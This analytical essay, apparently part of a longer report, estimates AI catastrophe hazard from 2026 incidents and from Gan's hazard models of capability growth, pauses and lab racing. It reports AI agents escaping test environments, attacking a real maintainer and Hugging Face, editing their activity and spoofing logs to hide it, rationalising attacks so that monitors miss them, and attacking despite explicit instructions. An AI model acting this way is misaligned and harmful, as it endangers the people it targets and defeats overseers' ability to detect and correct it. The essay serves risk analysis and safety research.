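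Because incidents have occurred and catastrophes have not, an analyst can compare incident frequency across models and estimate how the incident rate r changes with capability. Only q, the probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe, then needs an assumed slope limit. Since q cannot exceed 1, the catastrophe hazard h cannot exceed r, but with ten incidents a year that ceiling is far too high to be useful.

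OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra partly resemble the example. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks, and says in its system card that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. But Astra is also much better at hacking, and it attacked more often than Sol in AISI's simulation, so the direction of r seems to depend on the task.

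### How far an incident can go

For an incident like those of July to become a catastrophe, the agent would have to get through several further steps. For example, it might have to gain access to outside systems, keep that access after people noticed, reach something capable of mass harm, and cause the harm before anyone stopped it. If each of these four steps has a 10 percent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, q is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The tenfold rise in the example could therefore come from raising each chance only from 10 to 18 percent.

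Some steps can also change abruptly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95 percent lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 78 percent.

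According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network. An analyst who assumed that success could at most double with each model would have been badly wrong. But the result covers only part of an intrusion, because a real attacker would also have to get in from outside and evade a security team. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended.

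A more capable agent may also be better at hiding what it does. In AISI's July test, when people publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined from the Hugging Face incident were spoofed, so investigators could not simply rely on the logs. Concealment raises q because it leaves people less time to intervene, and it also lowers the number of incidents they record. If the halving in the example came entirely from better concealment, r would still be 20 a year and the hazard would have risen tenfold instead of fivefold.

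A model can defeat a monitor without trying to deceive it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. They then put as many as 16 pieces of information in its working notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even though it usually acknowledged when asked that an attack would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

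Reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI test immediately. Both claims may be right, but whether a monitor detects an incident can depend on how the model explains its actions.

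### What the incidents changed

Incidents can also reduce the hazard, because people respond to them. AISI stopped its related evaluations within about an hour of discovering the July attack, and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, and is adding monitors that can block an action during a test. Irregular paused its evaluations. OpenAI plans to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely.

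Whether such responses keep pace depends partly on how many incidents people notice. Suppose each new generation of models doubles q, and each incident that engineers notice leads to a fix that cuts q by a fifth. If engineers notice three incidents per generation, q is multiplied by 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02, and hardly changes. If they notice only one of the three, q is multiplied by 1.6 and roughly quadruples in three generations. In this example, developers have fewer chances to learn from a model that causes fewer incidents or hides more of them.

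A fix may also lower r without making the model safer. An agent without internet access cannot attack an outside website, but a customer might later run the same model with internet access. The drop in incidents would come from AISI's controls, so it would not carry over to that customer.

AISI built its September simulation from known cases, which helped it find similar behaviour in Astra before release. But it concluded that evaluators must also find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and called this an urgent and open technical question.

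### More incidents or more reports

The burst of disclosures in July and August does not by itself show that agents had begun to misbehave more often. The number of reported incidents is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the rate of incidents per unit of work and the share of incidents that are detected and disclosed. Suppose reports rise from 5 to 40 a year while agents do four times as much work and the share of incidents that becomes public rises from 20 to 80 percent. At an unchanged rate, reports would have risen sixteenfold, to 80, so the true rate has halved.

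Several of the summer's cases were found because people had started looking. Anthropic searched its old records after the events at OpenAI (see the section on its risk reports), and AISI began to audit its past evaluations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

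Public databases are not yet a good way to measure the trend. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that labels news stories as AI incidents or hazards. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers a product launch. Four days later, the OECD added *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which is partly about whether the model had cited earlier mathematicians properly. Both summaries are labelled as AI-generated. Neither describes an agent breaking into anything, but a simple count of entries would include both. Such a count probably follows press interest as much as events, and it has no denominator because the OECD does not know how many hours agents have worked.

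A developer's search of its own logs can be much more informative than a list of headlines, because the search has a known scope. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. It can still miss cases in which the log is wrong or the reviewing model accepts a bad justification.

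Outside investigators have had less information. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported, from the company's own account, that the behaviour behind the attack had first appeared more than two months earlier. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. If companies also logged how much work their agents had done and under which safeguards, analysts could calculate an incident rate.

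### Warnings and harmless endings

An optimist can point out that the incidents exposed weak test environments and unreliable models while the damage was still small. If failures gradually grow more serious, developers will have many more chances to correct them before one becomes a catastrophe. The repairs since July support this view, as does the cooperation between AISI and Anthropic, which shared transcripts and findings.

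The weeks before the incidents support it less well, because a warning is useful only if people respond before the next model makes their response inadequate. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 21 July, AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and four days later it began the runs in which agents attacked real people. It has since acknowledged that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

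A pessimist would reply that the harmless outcomes are weak evidence about the next generation of models. Even 20 independent incidents without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 14 percent on q, and only for the models involved. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together, so they do not count as 700 independent observations.

Why incidents ended harmlessly matters more than how many did. If an agent stopped because its only goal was to pass a test, a stronger agent with the same goal might stop there too, and q might rise little with capability. If it failed because its deception was unconvincing, a stronger agent could get further. AISI's most serious case ended because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public, who suspected it was malicious, opened it only in a secure environment. AISI described the margin in several cases as narrow and warned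 that human vigilance would not reliably stop a more capable agent.

The pessimist therefore has the better argument about q, because at least some of the endings depended on abilities that are improving. The optimist may still be right about the hazard if developers fix faults faster than q rises, but a fall in the number of incidents would not be enough to show this. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked in the restarted July incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment. Investigators could learn more by letting an attack succeed in a convincing simulation and observing whether the agent stops once it has completed its task.

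## Hazard models of AI development: what an early clean record can rule out

The incidents of 2026 provide counts of lesser failures, but no catastrophes have occurred from which to estimate how steeply the hazard rises with capability. An analyst who wants a complete hazard curve therefore has to assume its shape, as Gan does for a period in which AI systems increasingly do the research that improves them. Gan's formulas also give the probability of a clean record if the assumed danger were real. In the main scenario, the record would probably stay clean until shortly before the danger peaked.

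### Capability, speed and safety knowledge

Gan writes the hazard per month as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, on an index from 0 to 1. At 0, AI fully automates software engineering (the Automated Coder milestone). At 1, it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly hazard of operating a model. k(F) is the step hazard, the hazard per unit of capability of advancing to a stronger model. Multiplying k(F) by dF/dt, the speed at which capability rises, converts it to a monthly rate.

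S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for giving models the intended goals and for seeing what happens inside them. Gan measures S by its effect on hazard, so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both kinds.

If a lab doubles its speed, the monthly step hazard doubles, but the lab needs half as many months, so the total step hazard for a given gain in capability stays the same. The lab also spends half as long at each level, which halves its exposure to state hazard, but it has less time to build safety knowledge. Whether slowing down makes development safer therefore depends on how effective safety research is. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research enough to delay the final milestone by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

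### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The project's forecasters say they are highly uncertain and give the numbers "for the sake of example". The figures include the 75 percent risk at full speed, over the 18 months from the Automated Coder to the final milestone. That risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors capped each company's risk.

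Gan estimates how productive safety research must be by treating the 40 percent case as a 12-month pause at the start. The pause is a modelling assumption, since the proposal was to cap risk, not to pause for a year. This assumption implies that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

The other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that AI at the final milestone does research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder would with the same computing power. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, and that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range. This last assumption is more specific than the AI Futures Project's view, which was only that the early stages might carry less risk than the later ones. None of these hazard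 figures is estimated from data, and Gan presents the results as what the judgements imply.

In the resulting scenario, capability takes 15.1 months to reach the halfway point and 2.9 months to cover the rest. The hazard rises about 255-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, because the danger per unit of capability rises ninefold and progress becomes 28 times as fast. At the end, state and step hazard are each 2.82 a month before any protection. Eighteen months of safety research have brought S to 1.55, so the hazard is (2.82 + 2.82) × e^(−1.55), or 1.20 a month.

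### A clean record inside the scenario

Gan doesn't calculate what an observer would learn from a clean record, but the fitted curve is enough to work it out. The cumulative hazard over the 18 months is 1.386, and only a quarter of it (0.347) comes before month 15.1. The probability of no catastrophe by then is e^(−0.347), or 71 percent.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds between Gan's scenario and one with no hazard. A clean record has a probability of 0.71 in Gan's scenario and is certain in the other, so observing one lowers the probability of Gan's scenario from 50 percent to 0.71/(0.71 + 1), or about 41 percent.

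| Months without a catastrophe | Chance of this record in the scenario | Rule-of-three bound, per month | Scenario's hazard at that date, per month | Belief in the scenario, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 49% |
| 12 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 46% |
| 15.1 | 71% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 41% |
| 17 | 48% | 0.18 | 0.37 | 33% |
| 18 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.20 | 20% |

*Calculated from Gan's fitted curve. Gan does not report these figures, apart from the final hazard.*

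The rule-of-three bound on the hazard falls every month, while the hazard itself rises. At month 15.1 the bound is 0.20 a month. It correctly limits the average hazard up to then, which is 0.023 a month in the scenario, but the hazard at the end is six times the bound.

An observer who reached month 15.1 without a catastrophe would have little reason to relax. If Gan's scenario is right, the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining 2.9 months is 65 percent. Multiplying this by the observer's 41 percent belief in the scenario gives 27 percent. At the outset, the observer would have put the chance of a catastrophe in those months at 23 percent. The estimate rises because a catastrophe can happen in the final months only if none has happened earlier. The observer now knows that none has, and the clean record has not made the scenario much less likely.

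This result depends on the danger coming late. If the same 75 percent risk were spread evenly over the 18 months, a clean record to month 15.1 would have only a 31 percent chance, and belief in the scenario would fall to 24 percent. Gan assumes the danger comes late, so the calculation shows only that someone who already shares that assumption need not change their mind much after 15 clean months. It does not establish that a clean record really is uninformative.

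The clean record would also be weak evidence about whether safety research works. If each month of research produced half as much knowledge as Gan assumes, the full-speed risk would be 93.5 percent instead of 75, but the chance of a clean record to month 15.1 would only fall from 71 percent to 57. An observer who started with even odds on the two possibilities would, after seeing that record, be only 55 percent confident that research was as productive as Gan assumes.

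Experience with AI from before the Automated Coder does not affect any of these figures, because Gan starts counting hazard at that milestone.

### Lower probabilities of catastrophe

Many people would put the risk well below 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave 25 percent for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gan's estimate, which applies only if development goes ahead at full speed.

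Gan mainly asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. In the 75 percent scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The final model's state hazard without protection is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of allowed delay. The regulator therefore cannot keep the promise if research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the scenario assumes.

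Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. Under this plan, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then develops new models at the original speed while putting all its spare computing power into safety. It is still unknown whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

When Gan repeats the analysis with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, both thresholds stay the same. This is because the ceiling is lowered in proportion to the hazard, so safety research still has to achieve the same number of halvings. The clean record, by contrast, becomes even less informative:

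| Risk at full speed | Gan's matching ceiling, per month | Chance of a clean record to month 15.1 | Belief afterwards, from 50% | Hazard at the end, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 71% | 41% | 1.20 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 93% | 48% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 97% | 49% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 99% | 49.7% | 0.04 |

*The last three columns are calculated from the same curve, scaled to each level of risk.*

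In the 10 and 5 percent scenarios, the rule-of-three bound of 0.20 a month would hold to the end, so it misleads only in the more dangerous scenarios. The clean record is weak evidence about which scenario applies. Someone who began with even odds between the 75 and 5 percent scenarios would still give the 75 percent scenario a 42 percent chance after 15.1 months without a failure.

### Racing labs and paused countries

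Two more papers from November 2026 use the same hazard equation. One of them, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models how competition among three labs affects the speed of development. Each lab gains from arriving early but takes account of only a third of the hazard its speed adds for the industry. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, stretches development to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the limit lowers it to 3.8 percent.

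The speed of progress depends partly on how labs respond to one another and to better safeguards. In Gan's model, when every lab has to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls to 53.6 percent, but it would have fallen further without the faster race. A slope limit based on years of steady progress could therefore be too low for a period when labs speed up because models are safer.

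*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Because their computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need 5.74 months. The other country therefore has less time to respond, and deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after month 18.9.

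A pause can also produce a zero-event record if inspectors find no cheating. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret programme within 12 months. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but an observer who initially put the probability of cheating at 50 percent would still put it at 41 percent after a year without a finding.

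### Small steps or a difference in kind

Gan's hazard curve is smooth, but the value of experience with weaker systems depends on whether the real curve is smooth too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the first AI able to take over will differ in kind from everything developers have tested. In their view, developers can study and correct a system that is too weak to take over, but their methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so.

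Paul Christiano answered this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He objected that having to succeed at the first critical attempt doesn't mean researchers can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks that if capability rises in small steps, people can use what they learn from one generation of models to handle the next.

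If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, we can't justify any finite limit on how steeply hazard rises with capability, just as no such limit covers the step to the first model that can copy itself. The effective exposure from weaker systems is then zero.

Small steps make a finite limit on the slope plausible, but even a correct limit may not help much. If an analyst knew exactly how steeply the hazard rises in Gan's 75 percent scenario and was unsure only of its overall level, the 15.1 clean months would provide as much evidence as about nine clean days at the final level of hazard. The 95 percent upper bound on the final hazard would then be about 10 per month, almost nine times its actual value in the scenario.

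The better argument for learning from small steps therefore concerns safety knowledge, and Gan's model can vary how much of that knowledge carries over to stronger models. In the main scenario, everything researchers learn from weaker models protects equally well against stronger ones. If none of it carried over to the final model, the hazard at the end would be 5.6 a month instead of 1.20. If half of it were lost between the first milestone and the last, the plan that starts with a year of safety research would need a productivity of 1.07 times the assumed level, up from 0.69, so it would fail in the scenario as fitted.

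The loss of knowledge can also change when a pause is most useful. If all the knowledge carries over, a 12-month pause is most useful at the start. If half the knowledge fades and stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time to begin is month 9.2. Pausing then reduces the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. But waiting exposes people to the hazard of the models built in the meantime, and a strict ceiling may rule out the later date.

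Christiano is right that failures in weaker systems can teach researchers a great deal, but Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that researchers can't observe a takeover attempt that could have succeeded by studying those systems. Which point matters more depends on how much knowledge carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Researchers can measure part of this by developing a safety method on one generation of models and testing it unchanged on the next. Anthropic's continuity argument also relies on successive models being similar. Good results over several generations would support expecting only a modest loss of effectiveness at the next step, but they could not rule out a sudden loss at the point where a takeover becomes possible.

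Small steps in capability also have to leave enough time to learn from failures. In Gan's scenario, capability rises without jumps but passes through the upper half of the range in less than three months. If a serious failure at the halfway point took four months to investigate, development would be over before the investigation finished. Hazard may also jump while a capability index rises steadily, as the sudden success of OpenAI's newest models on AISI's hardest simulated network suggests.

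### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on figures like 75 percent. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecast deserves weight if it comes from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory. Forecasts of human extinction caused by AI have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgement. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at estimating the chance of something so rare and unusual.

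Gan's 75 percent is a judgement of this kind, and fitting equations to it does not make it more reliable. The objection applies most strongly to one of the AI Futures Project's own proposals, under which assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government might cap it at 1 percent a month. A clean record could hardly confirm that companies were meeting the cap, because the rule of three would require 300 company-months without a catastrophe. Three companies would need more than eight years to accumulate that record, and the period in question lasts 18 months. The AI Futures Project accepts that the assessments have to be forward-looking, because a single failure could be irreversible. It also expects companies to press the assessors for favourable results.

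A defender of such models can reply that some conclusions don't depend on the disputed number. Gan's thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are the same whether the full-speed risk is 5 or 75 percent, but only if the cap moves with the risk. A fixed cap of 1 percent a month for each of three companies would begin to restrict full-speed development at about month 11 if the risk is 75 percent, but only in about the last eight days if it is 5 percent. So for a fixed cap, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a policy based on an unreliable probability is unreliable too.

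Governments also can't avoid the problem by leaving probabilities out. Refusing an expensive precaution makes sense only if the risk it removes is small enough, which is itself a judgement about probability. A rough estimate is often enough. If the precaution behind Gan's 40 percent case cuts the hazard by the same proportion at every level of risk, it lowers a 75 percent risk by 35 percentage points and a 5 percent risk by about 3. A government that would adopt it for a 3-point reduction doesn't need to know which risk estimate is correct, but one that would adopt it only for a 20-point reduction does, and 15 months without a catastrophe would barely help it decide.
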